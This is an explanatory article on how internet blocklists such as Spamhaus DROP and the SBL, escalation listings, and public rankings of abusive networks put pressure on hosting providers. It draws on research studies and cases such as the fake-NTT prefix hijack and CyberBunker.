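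About 17.4% of the prefixes in the malicious-hosting category were allocated when Spamhaus listed them but no longer allocated by the end of March 2022. Registries can take addresses back for reasons unrelated to abuse, such as unpaid fees, so this is also only a correlation. In some cases, deallocation clearly influenced the DROP list. Registries had deallocated 8.8% of the prefixes that Spamhaus removed from DROP, and Spamhaus removed half of those within a week of the deallocation.

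There is better evidence that a listing prompts some holders to secure their addresses. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets a holder publish a signed statement of which AS may announce its prefix, and networks that check these statements can reject other announcements. Among prefixes that had no such statement when Spamhaus listed them, holders later published one for 42.5% of those that left DROP, but only 13.8% of those that stayed on it. The rate for prefixes that had never been listed was 22.3%. In 82.3% of cases, the new statement for a delisted prefix named a different AS from the one announcing it at the time of the listing, as one would expect if the rightful holder had regained control. Part of the difference in rates may arise because attentive holders are more likely both to get a prefix delisted and to publish a statement for it.

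Hijackers have ways around such checks. Networks also publish which AS will announce each prefix in older databases called Internet Routing Registries, and one of the largest, RADb, accepted entries without verifying them. Oliver and colleagues found 57 hijacked prefixes for which RADb contained an entry naming the hijacker's AS. In all but two cases, the hijacker began announcing the prefix less than a week after the entry appeared. One hijacker also got past RPKI. A Peruvian network had signed its prefix and then stopped announcing it in July 2020. That December the prefix reappeared through two Russian networks, in an announcement that falsely gave the Peruvian AS number as the origin and passed every RPKI check.

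A filter based on DROP would have rejected that route, whatever AS number the hijacker put on it, but only after Spamhaus had listed the prefix. Clayton, as director of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, warned on a RIPE mailing list that Spamhaus had compiled the list from hijacks it knew about. An announcement of a listed prefix is a bad sign, but a new hijacker may well choose blocks that are not on the list.

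### Official advice to internet providers

In guidance published in November 2025, CISA and its partner agencies recommend that internet providers and ordinary organisations compile a "high confidence" list of malicious addresses, ranges and ASes from several sources, and name DROP as one free source. They advise networks to check each entry before using it, considering how much legitimate traffic a filter would stop and whether to block an address, a range or a whole AS. Networks should also record why they added each filter, review the list regularly, and answer people who ask why they are being blocked. This is a lot of work for a small organisation, which may use DROP because it has nobody to make such judgements.

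The agencies suggest that providers block malicious ranges by default, tell their customers, and let those with a different tolerance for risk opt out. Providers can also offer ready-made filters for customers to apply themselves.

The agencies also propose that providers agree on a code of conduct and include it in their contracts and peering agreements. One suggestion is that providers block all the malicious ranges in an AS for a set period, such as 90 days, then ask the network's operator or its transit provider to confirm that the abusive customers have gone. They would renew the block each time nothing had changed. This targets the prefixes that mostly stayed up in Oliver and colleagues' data, because a host with a legitimate allocation and paying tenants has much more to lose from three months of isolation than a hijacker does. The agencies expect this kind of pressure to push criminals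 towards ordinary hosting companies, which respond to complaints and takedown requests.

The guidance is voluntary, and the code of conduct is still a proposal. If only one provider blocks a customer, it loses the revenue to a competitor, which is presumably why the agencies want a sector-wide agreement.

### The network posing as NTT

A case that Spamhaus published on 4 December 2026 shows what a listing can achieve when the companies along the route do not respond. Spamhaus tracks every large address block that appears or reappears in the global routing table, and in November it detected a group of apparently unrelated blocks that all came from AS214432, a network based in Britain. Spamhaus' *The NTT network that isn't NTT* traces the network to a small company that sells hosting, including servers with residential addresses, and so needs many IP addresses. In October the network's registered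 name had changed from "ZLIDC" to "NTT-Communications-Corporation". NTT is a Japanese telecommunications company with one of the world's largest transit networks, so an engineer who saw the name next to a strange route might well have assumed that the route was legitimate.

The dormant blocks began to reappear on 9 November, some for only a few hours at a time. The network announced 34 prefixes in total. Three belonged to its direct upstream, a Dutch network called Darkness Reigns, and the other 31 contained about 150,000 addresses. Nearly nine-tenths of those addresses (131,072) were in two /16s belonging to the German engineering company Siemens. The traffic went through Darkness Reigns and then Cogent, a large American transit provider.

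On 12 November Spamhaus automatically notified Darkness Reigns, Cogent, and both the abuse contact and the security team at Siemens. None had replied when Spamhaus published its findings 22 days later. Touil (2026) reports in *Spamhaus Lists 150,000 Hijacked IPs From a Fake NTT Network* that Spamhaus put the ranges on both the SBL and DROP. Networks that apply DROP could therefore stop exchanging traffic with the stolen blocks without waiting for a reply, while other networks remained exposed for as long as the routes were up.

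The silence of Darkness Reigns is not surprising, since it was carrying the hijacked routes and registry records no longer show it as the holder of its own address blocks. Siemens, the victim, had the most direct interest in acting, but it was not using the addresses and may not have seen an automatic notice about them as urgent. In an earlier hijack of dormant blocks, Spamhaus did reach one of the owners, the Canadian energy company TransAlta, which regained full control of its /16 and secured it through RPKI.

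Spamhaus ended its article with a request to Cogent, the large carrier on the route. By refusing the 31 prefixes from Darkness Reigns, Cogent could have made them unreachable for almost everyone at once, at least until the hijacker found another way to connect. Thousands of separate DROP users could not do this. Because the addresses plainly belonged to other companies, Cogent would not have needed to judge whether a host was negligent or criminal, or to disconnect any honest customers.

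## Widening a listing to press the hosting provider

When a host ignores notices about a spammer, a blocklist's publisher can list more of the host's addresses, including some that have never sent spam. This escalation listing causes problems for the host's other customers or its own staff until the host removes the spammer. Spamhaus keeps legitimate networks off DROP, so it escalates through the SBL, which mainly affects email.

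### From one address to the upstream

In September 2003 Hank Nussbacher, a network operator, shared a warning with the NANOG mailing list. One of Nussbacher's customers connected cybercafes in Africa, from which some visitors sent spam, and Nussbacher's network blocked the source of each complaint within 48 hours. Someone at a university that used the SBL had written to say that this might not be enough, and described how many blocklists widen a listing when the spam continues. With two steps added that publishers have also used, the procedure for the spammer at 192.0.2.99 would be:

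1. The publisher lists 192.0.2.99 because it has sent spam, and notifies the host.
2. The spam continues from nearby addresses. The publisher looks up the smallest block registered to the customer, say the 16 addresses of 192.0.2.96/28, and lists all of it. If the registration is accurate, this still affects only the spammer.
3. The host does nothing, or moves the spammer to a different range. The publisher lists neighbouring ranges, perhaps 192.0.2.0/24 and then the /20 around it. From here on, the listing hits bystander customers, who share the host's address space but did nothing wrong.
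4. The publisher lists the host's own mail servers, so that its invoices and replies to customers start to bounce.
5. The publisher lists the host's whole network.
6. If even that fails, the publisher turns to the host's upstream and lists the upstream's corporate mail servers or its address space.

Blocklist publishers can skip steps or change their order, and most cases end at the first step. On 30 September 2026, the French hosting company Scaleway announced that Spamhaus had listed one of its addresses, and 12 minutes later it reported the address clear, according to its status page (Scaleway, 2026). The listing may have begun some time before the first notice.

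Steve Linford, Spamhaus's founder, replied to Nussbacher that SPEWS, another blocklist, used this procedure, and that the description was "not at all accurate for the SBL". He said Spamhaus did not "expand listings sideways into customer space or block whole ISPs", at least in the United States and Europe. He added that it escalated over a single spammer only if the problem was chronic, and only after contacting the provider and trying everything else.

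Under its current policy, if a network appears to threaten users of its lists, Spamhaus may extend SBL listings to the network's own infrastructure, to larger address ranges, to the entire network, or to other networks connected with it through AS numbers or registry records. An upstream provider could also qualify for a listing in its own right, because the SBL covers bulletproof hosting, which Spamhaus defines to include services whose operators tacitly refuse to disconnect customers engaged in spam or cybercrime.

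In slides from October 2024, Spamhaus (2024) said that it rarely escalates and does so only as a last resort, when a provider fails to resolve a problem, lies about having resolved it, does not respond, or refuses to act. All four triggers call for judgement, and a slow abuse desk may look much the same to Spamhaus as a complicit one for the first few weeks.

Publishers have two reasons for listing addresses that have not sent spam. The first is that they expect abuse from them. Lewis and Sergeant note that some lists include a whole range because abuse from a few of its addresses suggests that the rest are, or soon will be, abusive too. The second is to press the hosting provider, which a publisher may do even when it knows the neighbouring addresses are harmless. Spamhaus describes its escalation policy as protection for its users, which fits the first reason better, but an escalation that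 ends once the provider removes one customer also puts pressure on the provider.

### What a provider stands to lose

Consider a provider that cares only about money. Let *R* be what the abusive customer pays each month, *n* the number of bystander customers in the listed range, *p* what each of them pays, and *q* the share of them who leave because of the listing. The provider does better by dropping the abuser when

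*n* × *q* × *p* > *R*

Suppose, for illustration, that the abuser pays €4,000 a month, the other customers pay €20 each, and 10% of those others leave if their addresses are listed.

| Range listed | Other customers | Customers who leave | Monthly revenue lost | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| /24 | 250 | 25 | €500 | Keep the abuser |
| /21 | 2,000 | 200 | €4,000 | No difference |
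| /20 | 4,000 | 400 | €8,000 | Drop the abuser |

Listing the /24 hurts 250 innocent customers and achieves nothing, because the provider would rather lose €500 than €4,000. The publisher has to widen the listing beyond a /21 before the provider's interest changes.

The provider may give in earlier if it expects the listing to grow. A 50% chance of losing €8,000 is an expected loss of €4,000, so a provider that thinks the publisher is more likely than not to list the /20 should drop the abuser immediately. A publisher known for following through can therefore get abusers dropped without hurting many bystanders, but it only earns that reputation by sometimes carrying out its threats.

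The provider also has to believe that removing the abuser will end the listing. If the publisher is slow to lift it, the provider loses the abuser's €4,000 and keeps losing its other customers. In the NANOG thread, one provider's representative complained that Spamhaus had blocked its entire network over two customers the company was already working to remove, and had not answered recent requests to delist customers the company had disconnected. Linford had just told the list that Spamhaus did not block whole American or European providers. It is unclear from the thread who was right, but a publisher that ignores such requests gives providers less reason to disconnect abusers.

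The share of customers who leave, *q*, depends mostly on how many mail servers use the list. If hardly any do, customers notice nothing, and widening the listing does little. With *q* at 0.1% instead of 10%, the publisher in the example would have to list ranges containing 200,000 other customers to reach the same €4,000. *q* also depends on what customers use their servers for. An online shop whose order confirmations bounce has a reason to move at once, while someone who rents a server to host a website may never find out about an SBL listing.

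The formula leaves out some factors. The provider's staff have to answer complaints and may have to move customers to clean addresses, and this extra work makes dropping the abuser more attractive. But the abuser may have a contract that the provider cannot easily break, or the law may forbid the provider to act on an outsider's accusation.

### Hosts with no innocent customers

A bulletproof host has almost no bystander customers, so *n* and the left side of the inequality are both close to zero. Its customers expected blocklistings when they signed up, and many of them run phishing pages or botnet controllers that do not depend on sending mail. Dropping one spammer would not end the listing, because the host's other customers would still justify it. Widening the listing within the host's network therefore does not affect any customer whose departure would change the host's mind.

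The host's transit provider, by contrast, earns one fee from the bulletproof host and many from ordinary customers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the host pays €10,000 a month for transit and 500 other customers pay €2,000 each. If a listing of the transit provider drives away 2% of those customers, the provider loses 10 customers and €20,000 a month. That is twice what the host pays, so keeping the host is no longer worth it, even though the host itself has lost nothing.

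Listed hosts understood this pressure. Krebs on Security (2016), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, published chat logs from March 2013 in which operators of listed hosts discussed Spamhaus's new listings. One predicted that Spamhaus would next force their upstream providers to disconnect them. Another thought some of the networks were too big for that. A third complained that an upstream provider did not really make the decision, because Spamhaus had "coerced" it "through damages".

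The participant who trusted size to protect a network from being listed had a point. Very large networks have more innocent customers to lose, but a publisher that lists one also annoys its own users, who stop receiving mail they want, as MAPS learned when it blackholed MSN. Widening a listing probably works best against middle-sized providers, which have enough honest customers to worry about losing them but too few for mail administrators elsewhere to object.

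Some upstream providers also resist. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* describes a German transit provider that had long relationships with hosts linked to a Russian disinformation network and stayed connected to Aeza International, which the United States and Britain have sanctioned. A representative of aurologic responded that Aeza Group, a related company, was not its contractual customer, that abuse volumes were low, that it investigated problems itself, and that it complied with German law. A transit provider that takes this view will wait for a court order, and as long as it keeps the host connected, a blocklist's only recourse is to put pressure on the transit provider too.

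### SPEWS, Sprint and Shanghai

SPEWS, the Spam Prevention Early Warning System, was the list most associated with widening in the early 2000s. Its operators were anonymous and could not be contacted, so a provider that wanted a listing removed had to post in a public newsgroup about spam and hope they read it. SPEWS first listed a spammer's own addresses, then more and more of the provider's space if the spammer stayed. This hurt the provider's other customers, who often learned about SPEWS when their mail bounced. Some providers removed spammers to escape the listing. But it was hard to trust that doing so would work, because a provider could not ask the operators what it had to do or show them that it had done it. SPEWS stopped updating its list in 2006.

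Spamhaus had more success with a narrower measure, listing the corporate mail servers of Sprint, a large American carrier with a reputation for tolerating spammers. Sprint responded by appointing a new head of abuse with the power to terminate customers, and Spamhaus removed the servers from the SBL. This account comes from *williams spamhaus blacklist*, a NANOG post by richard, who plainly sympathised with Spamhaus and considered Sprint's network "now fairly clean". The poster thought that Williams, another American carrier, must have severe problems too, because Spamhaus did not list a provider's corporate mail servers lightly.

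Listing Sprint's mail servers changed the calculation without relying on *n*. Sprint's employees could not get their mail through, so the people losing time and business were colleagues of those who decided whether to keep the spammers. It may also have mattered that the problem now reached managers who had never read an abuse report.

Linford admitted one large exception to Spamhaus's restraint. In 2003 it was blocking large parts of the address space that Chinanet Shanghai used for ADSL broadband, because the network had 120 separate SBL listings. The block affected broadband customers in Shanghai who had no connection with the spammers. Linford described all the spammers as American. They hosted their sites in Shanghai, controlled them remotely from the United States, and sent their mail through hijacked computers elsewhere. According to Linford, Chinanet Shanghai had promised to start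 finding and removing the spammers, and the escalation should end "any moment now".

That is evidence of a promise, not of a clean-up. It also shows how unevenly blocklist publishers can apply this pressure. Linford explained the difference by saying spammers had moved "offshore", but innocent customers in Shanghai had no more control over the spammers than those in London did. It was easier for Spamhaus to block Shanghai partly because fewer of its users expected mail from there.

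### The Austrian registry and A2B Internet

In June 2007 Spamhaus asked nic.at, the registry for Austria's .at domain names, to suspend domains that a phishing gang was using to steal bank customers' details. The registry refused, arguing that Austrian law did not let it suspend a domain on such a request, and it wanted proof that the registrants had given false identities. Spamhaus put nic.at's mail server on the SBL for several days, under a category for those who knowingly provide a spam support service for profit.

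The listing disrupted mail between the registry and the people who dealt with it, most of whom had nothing to do with phishing. It does not seem to have changed the registry's position. The phishing domains eventually stopped working because their DNS providers, rather than the registry, deleted or suspended them.

The registry earned only small fees from the phishing domains, so it had little financial reason to keep them. It believed that suspending them would be illegal, and blocking its email did not remove that obstacle. Spamhaus could reasonably answer that bank customers were losing money while the registry waited for paperwork. Still, "knowing supporter of spam for profit" was a poor description of a national registry in a dispute about its legal powers.

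In 2011, Spamhaus asked A2B Internet to disconnect CyberBunker, a Dutch hosting business that operated from a former NATO bunker and advertised bulletproof hosting. A2B, which was CyberBunker's upstream provider, at first blocked only a single address that it linked to spam. Spamhaus then listed A2B's own address space, so A2B's other customers had trouble sending mail. A2B disconnected CyberBunker, then complained to the Dutch police that Spamhaus had extorted it.

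Within days, Spamhaus got what it wanted from A2B, the company for which the inequality held, rather than from CyberBunker. CyberBunker found other connections and stayed open. After Spamhaus again listed several of CyberBunker's ranges, CyberBunker's associates retaliated with the 2013 attack. A bulletproof host loses some money and time when one upstream disconnects it, and the blocklist publisher then has to press the next upstream.

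### UCEPROTECT and Scaleway

UCEPROTECT, a blocklist based in the German-speaking countries, widens its listings automatically. Its Level 1 list contains individual addresses, Level 2 ranges, and Level 3 entire autonomous systems from which it has counted too much abuse. A large host can therefore find all its customers listed without ever having refused to deal with a particular spammer. UCEPROTECT also sells faster removal, which Lewis and Sergeant's guidelines forbid.

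In January 2021, after changing its policy, UCEPROTECT added AS12876, Scaleway's main network, to its Level 3 list. Scaleway investigated for two weeks and asked for an exemption, which UCEPROTECT refused. Scaleway closed the incident on 3 February, concluding in *UCEPROTECT ASN Blacklist* (2021) that the listing affected "little to no mail services", because few mail servers used the list. It decided to take no further action.

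This was the widest listing a publisher can make of a single network, and it failed because *q* was close to zero. Scaleway had an interest in playing the matter down, but a host of its size would probably have heard from many customers if their mail had been bouncing. The French domain and hosting company Gandi also refused to pay UCEPROTECT and urged website owners to ignore any list that charges for removal. Gandi did not object to blocklists in general and described Spamhaus as a partner.

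Later episodes suggest that UCEPROTECT still causes some trouble. Scaleway's ranges were on Level 3 again in November 2024, and this time its engineers said they were working on the problem. The incident lasted four days. IsDown's *Outage in Scaleway* (2024) marks it as major but does not record how it ended.

In May 2026, Alain (2026), a volunteer for the Tor anonymity network, described losing a newly rented server on Scaleway's network in less than 24 hours. Alain ran exit nodes, the last relays that Tor users' traffic passes through, so abuse by those users appeared to come from Alain's own address. Alain wrote of having to pay $100 because of the blocklist UCEPROTECT, and decided to move to another host. If this account is right, someone between Scaleway and the customer passed the cost to the customer who attracted complaints instead of fighting the list or cleaning up the network.

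On 1 December 2026 Scaleway reported that Spamhaus SBL listings were degrading email delivery for two of its products, Hosting and Dedibox Hosting, and that it was investigating, according to a copy of the notice in outages.live's *[WebHosting]* (2026). The next day Touil (2026) reported in *Scaleway Hosting Email Hit by Spamhaus SBL Listings* that Spamhaus had listed several of Scaleway's IPv4 ranges, and that the affected customers were among those whose web hosting came with a dedicated IP address.

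These listings may not have been an escalation, because Spamhaus also lists ranges on direct evidence against the customers who use them, and Scaleway gave no reason for the listings in its notice. It is too early to tell whether Scaleway gave in to any demand. When UCEPROTECT listed Scaleway's whole network in 2021, Scaleway judged that the listing had made almost no difference, but a few ranges on the SBL were enough for it to announce degraded service. The effect of a listing appears to depend more on how many mail servers use the blocklist than on how much of the provider's network is listed.

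### Harming bystanders to move a provider

Defenders of widening argue that providers respond to nothing else. Spamhaus points out that police and courts are often far too slow to stop abuse, and that laws differ between countries. It therefore expects every provider to write rules against abuse into its contracts and enforce them, even on its customers' customers, as a condition of exchanging mail with users of Spamhaus's lists. The Dutch host whose records Bijmans and colleagues studied fits the argument, since it ignored most complaints but reacted to blocklisting.

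Jeffrey Lyon, a representative of Black Lotus, a company that protected websites from DDoS attacks, said on NANOG that an email to the abuse desk would not be enough to get a website shut down, because the company had to follow due process. A Spamhaus listing of the customer, however, was "sufficient". A critic replied that the company's abuse policy was then "strictly designed to avoid RBL listings and nothing else".

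The critic meant this as an insult, and it also describes a real limit of blocklists. A provider that acts only to avoid listings will ignore any abuse the lists don't cover. But the spammer still loses the server, even if the provider acts out of self-interest. The bigger weakness in the argument is that Lyon was talking about an ordinary listing of the customer, which is the first step in the escalation. Lyon's remark shows that listings get providers to act, but it doesn't show that publishers have to list innocent parties. However, Black Lotus may have acted at the first step because it knew about the later ones.

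Providers also feel pressure from sources other than widened listings. The Dutch host reacted to police inquiries and the threat of losing peering too. These pressures are slower or rarer than a listing, which is a good reason to have blocklists but a weaker reason to extend them to people who have done nothing wrong.

The objection to widening is that it punishes innocent customers to coerce their provider. A customer in the /20 who has sent no spam has probably never heard of the spammer, and cannot ask for removal from the SBL because Spamhaus accepts requests only from the provider. Blocklist publishers usually reply that nobody has a right to have their mail accepted. Lewis and Sergeant find the term "collateral damage" emotionally loaded, and see nothing wrong with such damage if publishers disclose how broad their listings are so that administrators can decide whether to accept the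 risk.

This is a good answer for listings based on prediction. An administrator who refuses a whole range because most of its mail is spam gets less spam and loses a few legitimate messages. It is a less convincing answer for listings meant to press the provider. Refusing mail from 4,000 harmless customers does not protect the university's staff from anything, at least until the provider gives way. The administrator might still agree to take part, as people join a boycott, but would need to know that the listing was being used this way. The SBL returns the same code, 127.0.0.2, for a spammer's own address and for a neighbour in an escalation, so a mail server cannot apply one kind of listing and ignore the other.

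Another reply is that the bystanders help keep the provider in business and are free to leave. Some are, and a business that depends on email could reasonably check a host's reputation before signing up. But most customers have no way to see whom else their host serves, moving a server takes work, and a customer of a reseller may not know whose addresses it is using. The publisher also relies on that freedom to put pressure on the provider. In the example above, the provider gives way because 400 customers go to the trouble of moving.

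Widening a listing to press the provider differs from ordinary overblocking because it works only if honest customers suffer. If *q* is zero, nothing happens. A publisher that lists a range by prediction, by contrast, would be pleased to learn that no honest customer had suffered. Anyone who believes it is wrong to use people to put pressure on their provider will object to widening even when it works.

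Someone who judges by results will also count the harm to other innocent people, those who receive the spam and lose money to the phishing. Their losses can easily outweigh a few weeks of bounced mail for a few thousand customers, if the abuse is serious and the provider will give in. Whether the provider will give in is often in doubt. Listing the /24 in the example hurts 250 people and achieves nothing, and the listing of nic.at apparently achieved nothing either.

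Both views support listing the provider's own mail servers before its customers' addresses, because the harm falls mainly on the company that makes the decision. This approach worked on Sprint, but it doesn't work against a bulletproof host that communicates with its customers over chat. A small provider may also send its own mail and its customers' mail through the same servers, so listing them would still harm innocent customers.

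## Public rankings of the worst networks

A public ranking of the worst networks also puts pressure on hosting providers, but it doesn't block traffic, so uninvolved customers' mail doesn't bounce. It relies on embarrassment, since a provider's customers, transit providers and regulators may see the ranking, and its managers may not want to be near the top. Whether a provider deserves its place depends on how the publisher combines thousands of abuse reports into one score.

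### From abuse reports to a rank

Dutch police once asked researchers at Delft University of Technology which hosting providers in the country were the worst. To answer them, Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers*, went through these steps:

1. **Collect reports.** They combined eight feeds from 2014, covering malware, phishing, botnet controllers, child sexual abuse material and police takedown requests.
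2. **Map each report to a network.** They used the AS that announced the address. This can blame a provider for a reseller's customers, and some ASes belong to banks or universities rather than hosts.
3. **Count.** They counted each combination of domain and IP address once, because a single shared server can hold many abusive sites.
4. **Adjust for size.** They divided each count by the size of the provider.
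5. **Rank.** They ranked the providers separately for each feed and each measure of size.
6. **Combine the rankings.** They used a Borda count, a voting method. In a ranking of *n* providers, the *k*th worst gets *n* + 1 − *k* points, and each provider's points are added up.

Suppose there are 100 providers. One that ranks worst for malware but 40th for phishing gets 100 + 61 = 161 points. Another that ranks tenth for both gets 91 + 91 = 182 and is rated worse overall. The method ignores the size of the gaps between providers, so a host with ten times as much malware as the runner-up scores only one point more in that category.

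Each feed counted equally in the ranking, although one contained 725 reports and another more than 15,000. A publisher who considers some kinds of abuse more serious can give them extra weight, but the data do not determine how much. When Noroozian and colleagues instead weighted each feed by how many of its reports appeared in no other feed, 14 of the 20 worst providers stayed in the top 20.

They separately measured how long abuse stayed online, which was only weakly correlated with the amount of abuse (0.36, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Any host can have a customer whose website gets hacked, but a host that leaves the phishing page up for weeks is more to blame.

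### Dividing by size

The adjustment for size can reverse a ranking. Consider two invented networks:

| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addresses | 1,000,000 | 1,024 |
| Listed addresses | 5,000 | 400 |
| Share listed | 0.5% | 39% |
| Unlisted addresses for each listed one | 199 | 1.6 |

A has more listed addresses, but a larger share of B's addresses are listed. A is the better target for someone who wants less abuse on the internet, because cleaning up a tenth of its listed addresses would remove 500, more than the 400 listed in B. The share is more useful for deciding whether to block a whole network. Blocking B would cut off 624 unlisted addresses to stop 400 listed ones, while blocking A would cut off 995,000 to stop 5,000.

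Rates are unreliable for very small networks. A host with 256 addresses and five hacked websites has a rate of 2%, four times that of A. A host can also manipulate its rate. If B leased a /16 and left it idle, the share of its addresses that are listed would fall from 39% to 0.6%, even if B kept all its abusive customers.

There are also several ways to measure size. Noroozian and colleagues used the number of addresses a network announces, the number that actually host websites, and the number of domains hosted. Announced addresses are the easiest to count, but using them favours large providers that use much of their space for something other than hosting. Of the 20 worst providers in the combined ranking, only seven were in the top 20 under all three measures. Each of the other 13 could have objected that a reasonable measure left it out of the top 20.

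### What an abuse count measures

In 2013 the security company McAfee ranked the Netherlands third in the world for hosting botnet controllers. A Dutch news organisation called the country a paradise for cybercriminals, and the debate reached parliament. The hosting industry's association replied that the Netherlands ranked high because it had so many servers.

*Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017) supports the association's argument. It modelled the number of phishing domains at 45,358 hosting providers in 2015, using four facts about each provider: how many addresses it had, how many of those hosted websites, how many domains it hosted, and what percentage of the domains were on shared addresses. These facts explained 84% of the variation in phishing counts.

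They then compared 105 providers chosen for their similarity. Hosts with popular websites or widely used publishing software had more phishing, and those that charged higher prices had less. Such factors explained 77% of the remaining variation, which leaves little for differences in security effort to explain. However, the researchers could not observe effort directly, and price may partly reflect it, since a more expensive host can afford a better abuse desk.

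Phishing pages mostly sit on the hacked accounts of honest customers, so these results reflect ordinary hosts more than bulletproof ones. A few criminal hosts among 45,358 would hardly change the overall percentage, but they could still stand out in a ranking based on how far each host's count exceeds the number expected for its size and business. Such a ranking would be fairer than one based on count alone, but harder to explain to the public.

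### Rankings from FIRE to Interisle

Spamhaus publishes statistics on which networks have the most listings. Large hosts and those with many resellers tend to do badly on raw counts like these.

HostExploit, an anti-cybercrime organisation, published an index of the world's worst hosts, but did not fully disclose its method. It repeatedly ranked the Dutch company Ecatel worst. According to an article reposted by Packet Storm as *The Cesspool Of The Internet Is To Be Found In A Village In North Holland*, this achieved nothing except threats of legal action from Ecatel. In February 2012 the head of HostExploit flew to the Netherlands and spent a day taking the police through a thick report.

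The 2009 research system FIRE ("FInding Rogue nEtworks") combined data on malware, phishing and spam from three sources, including Spamhaus (Maggi 2011, *When the FIRE BURNs*). In *FIRE*, Stone-Gross, Kruegel and colleagues argued that the duration of malicious activity best distinguishes rogue networks from others, so a network full of briefly hacked machines should not count as rogue.

*ASwatch* (Konte, Perdisci and Feamster, 2015) identifies malicious networks by their routing habits instead of counting abuse. It looks for signs that a network is trying to avoid detection, such as announcing routes for only a short time, so it could flag networks that appeared in no abuse feed. Over nearly three years it detected about 72% of the known malicious networks, compared with 34% for BGP Ranking, which uses abuse data, according to CIRCL's *BGP Ranking used as key evaluation reference in an international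 academic paper* (2015). CIRCL, a computer emergency team in Luxembourg, developed BGP Ranking, so it had no reason to overstate ASwatch's results.

ICS-FORTH, a Greek research institute, reported in a talk announcement that in another test ASwatch detected up to 93% of malicious networks and wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate ones. If that error rate held for all 79,532 ASes in the October 2026 count, ASwatch would wrongly flag almost 4,000 networks. That many errors may be acceptable in a list of networks to investigate, but not in one that names them publicly.

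The consulting group Interisle publishes counts of spam, malware and phishing by hosting network, each covering three months. For *DROP These Hosting Networks Before They Get the Drop on You* (2026), Piscitello used the AI model Claude to compare these counts with Spamhaus's ASN-DROP list, and found 42 networks that appeared in all three counts and on the list. Piscitello then selected those with fewer than 1,048 addresses, because a lot of abuse from a very small network suggests a bulletproof host. This is a quick way to use abuse rates to find networks like B.

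Piscitello examined seven networks more closely and could not confirm that one of them, Neon Core Network, was a bulletproof host, though several other sources linked it to abuse. The post suggests that cautious organisations block the seven first, then the 42, then everything on ASN-DROP. A network's appearance in four datasets is weaker evidence if the datasets share sources. *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, an industry representative's article on CircleID, makes a related complaint about Interisle's work on domain names, arguing that a domain's presence on a blocklist does not prove that a registry should suspend it.

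Spamhaus and Interisle still publish their figures. FIRE and HostExploit's index appear to have lapsed, and ASwatch was a research project rather than a regular publication.

### The SpamRankings.net experiments

From May 2011, SpamRankings.net named each month the ten organisations in a country whose networks sent the most spam. Most of this spam came from hijacked computers, so the organisations were usually careless rather than criminal. In *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure*, Tang, Linden and colleagues (2013) used the site to test whether publicity changes behaviour. They published rankings for the United States, Canada, Belgium and Turkey, and kept the same data private for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Iran. The sample contained 1,718 autonomous systems.

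After adjusting for earlier spam and network size, the researchers estimated that publication reduced spam by about 16%. The networks that had sent the most spam responded most. One medical centre's security chief told them that after the centre ranked first, staff found a user's account that had sent thousands of spam messages and had the password changed, which stopped the spam.

The researchers chose the countries themselves, partly because they could get publicity there. Spam was falling everywhere, and in the raw figures it fell by an average of 55% in the four countries with rankings and 46% in the four without. But it fell by 71% in the Netherlands, which had no ranking, more than in any country with one. Without Iran, another country with no ranking, where spam fell by only 20%, the two averages are almost the same. The 16% estimate therefore depends heavily on the statistical adjustments.

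Even a large improvement can be hard to interpret. In July 2011 recorded spam from the medical organisations in the rankings fell almost to zero within weeks. Quarterman, one of the people behind the site, wondered whether the organisations had stopped the spam or had merely persuaded the blocklists that supplied the data to exempt their addresses.

Better evidence comes from a randomised trial of 7,919 American organisations by He, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?* They divided the organisations into groups of three, matched by industry and size. One member of each group received no report, another received a private report on its spam, and the third received a similar report and was told that anyone could look up its results online. According to Brooks, in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, the private reports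 had no effect over the following six months. Among the organisations whose results were public, the quarter that had sent the most spam cut it by a third, while the smaller spammers did not respond.

If the organisations had simply not known about their spam, the private reports emailed to them in this trial should have helped. Banks, hospitals, universities and technology companies, which depend on people trusting them with data, were among the most responsive.

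A later analysis of the first experiment also suggests that reputation matters. Tang and Whinston (2020), in *Do Reputational Sanctions Deter Negligence in Information Security Management?*, found that organisations in the published top ten reduced spam more than other organisations in the same country. The effect was stronger for large organisations and for those that provide network access or transit to others.

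*Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness* reports the most relevant trial for hosting companies, which Zhuang, Choi and colleagues ran on 1,262 firms in six Asian countries and regions. In 2017 the researchers emailed half of the firms three times about their spam and the phishing websites on their networks, and published the results online. Spam fell after the first two emails, but the third had no clear effect. Among firms that had been sending spam, the estimated reduction was roughly a third.

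Phishing did not fall overall. It fell slightly among firms outside the hosting business, but not among internet providers and web hosts. Only 124 firms had any phishing sites, a small sample, but the difference makes sense because a host that removes a phishing site may be disconnecting a paying customer, while a company that removes spam-sending malware is fixing its own computers.

### The Netherlands names two hosts

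The Dutch government tried shaming hosts over child sexual abuse material. In June 2020 the justice minister, Ferdinand Grapperhaus, wrote to 17 companies that had such images on their servers and gave them until September to act. A police-backed service that compares images with a database of known material had checked 67 million by early July. By September the figure was 18.2 billion, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICT companies should do more to remove child sexual abuse from the Internet* (2020). The increase came before the minister had publicly named anyone, so the threat of exposure may have been enough to make some companies act.

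In October the minister named two hosts, NForce and IP Volume. NForce, a medium-sized company, had received 179,610 reports in eight months, or 94% of the Dutch total. IP Volume had obstructed reports until the national hotline passed them to the police.

NForce's share stayed above 90% through 2021, then reports about it fell to zero in January 2022. NForce had asked the customers responsible to leave, according to *CSAM Hosting Monitor* (Lone, Gañán and van Eeten, 2022). These customers were legitimate image-sharing sites that strangers were abusing. They moved abroad, where they may be harder to reach and slower to remove material. IP Volume also dropped out of the top five. In late 2021 it asked for the researchers' data and compared it with its own records.

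NForce had ranked first because the ranking counted reports. In the 2021 test it removed all the reported material within 24 hours, while a much smaller host, Telegram Messenger Inc (unrelated to the messaging app), removed 6%. A ranking by how long material stayed online would have put the smaller host far above NForce.

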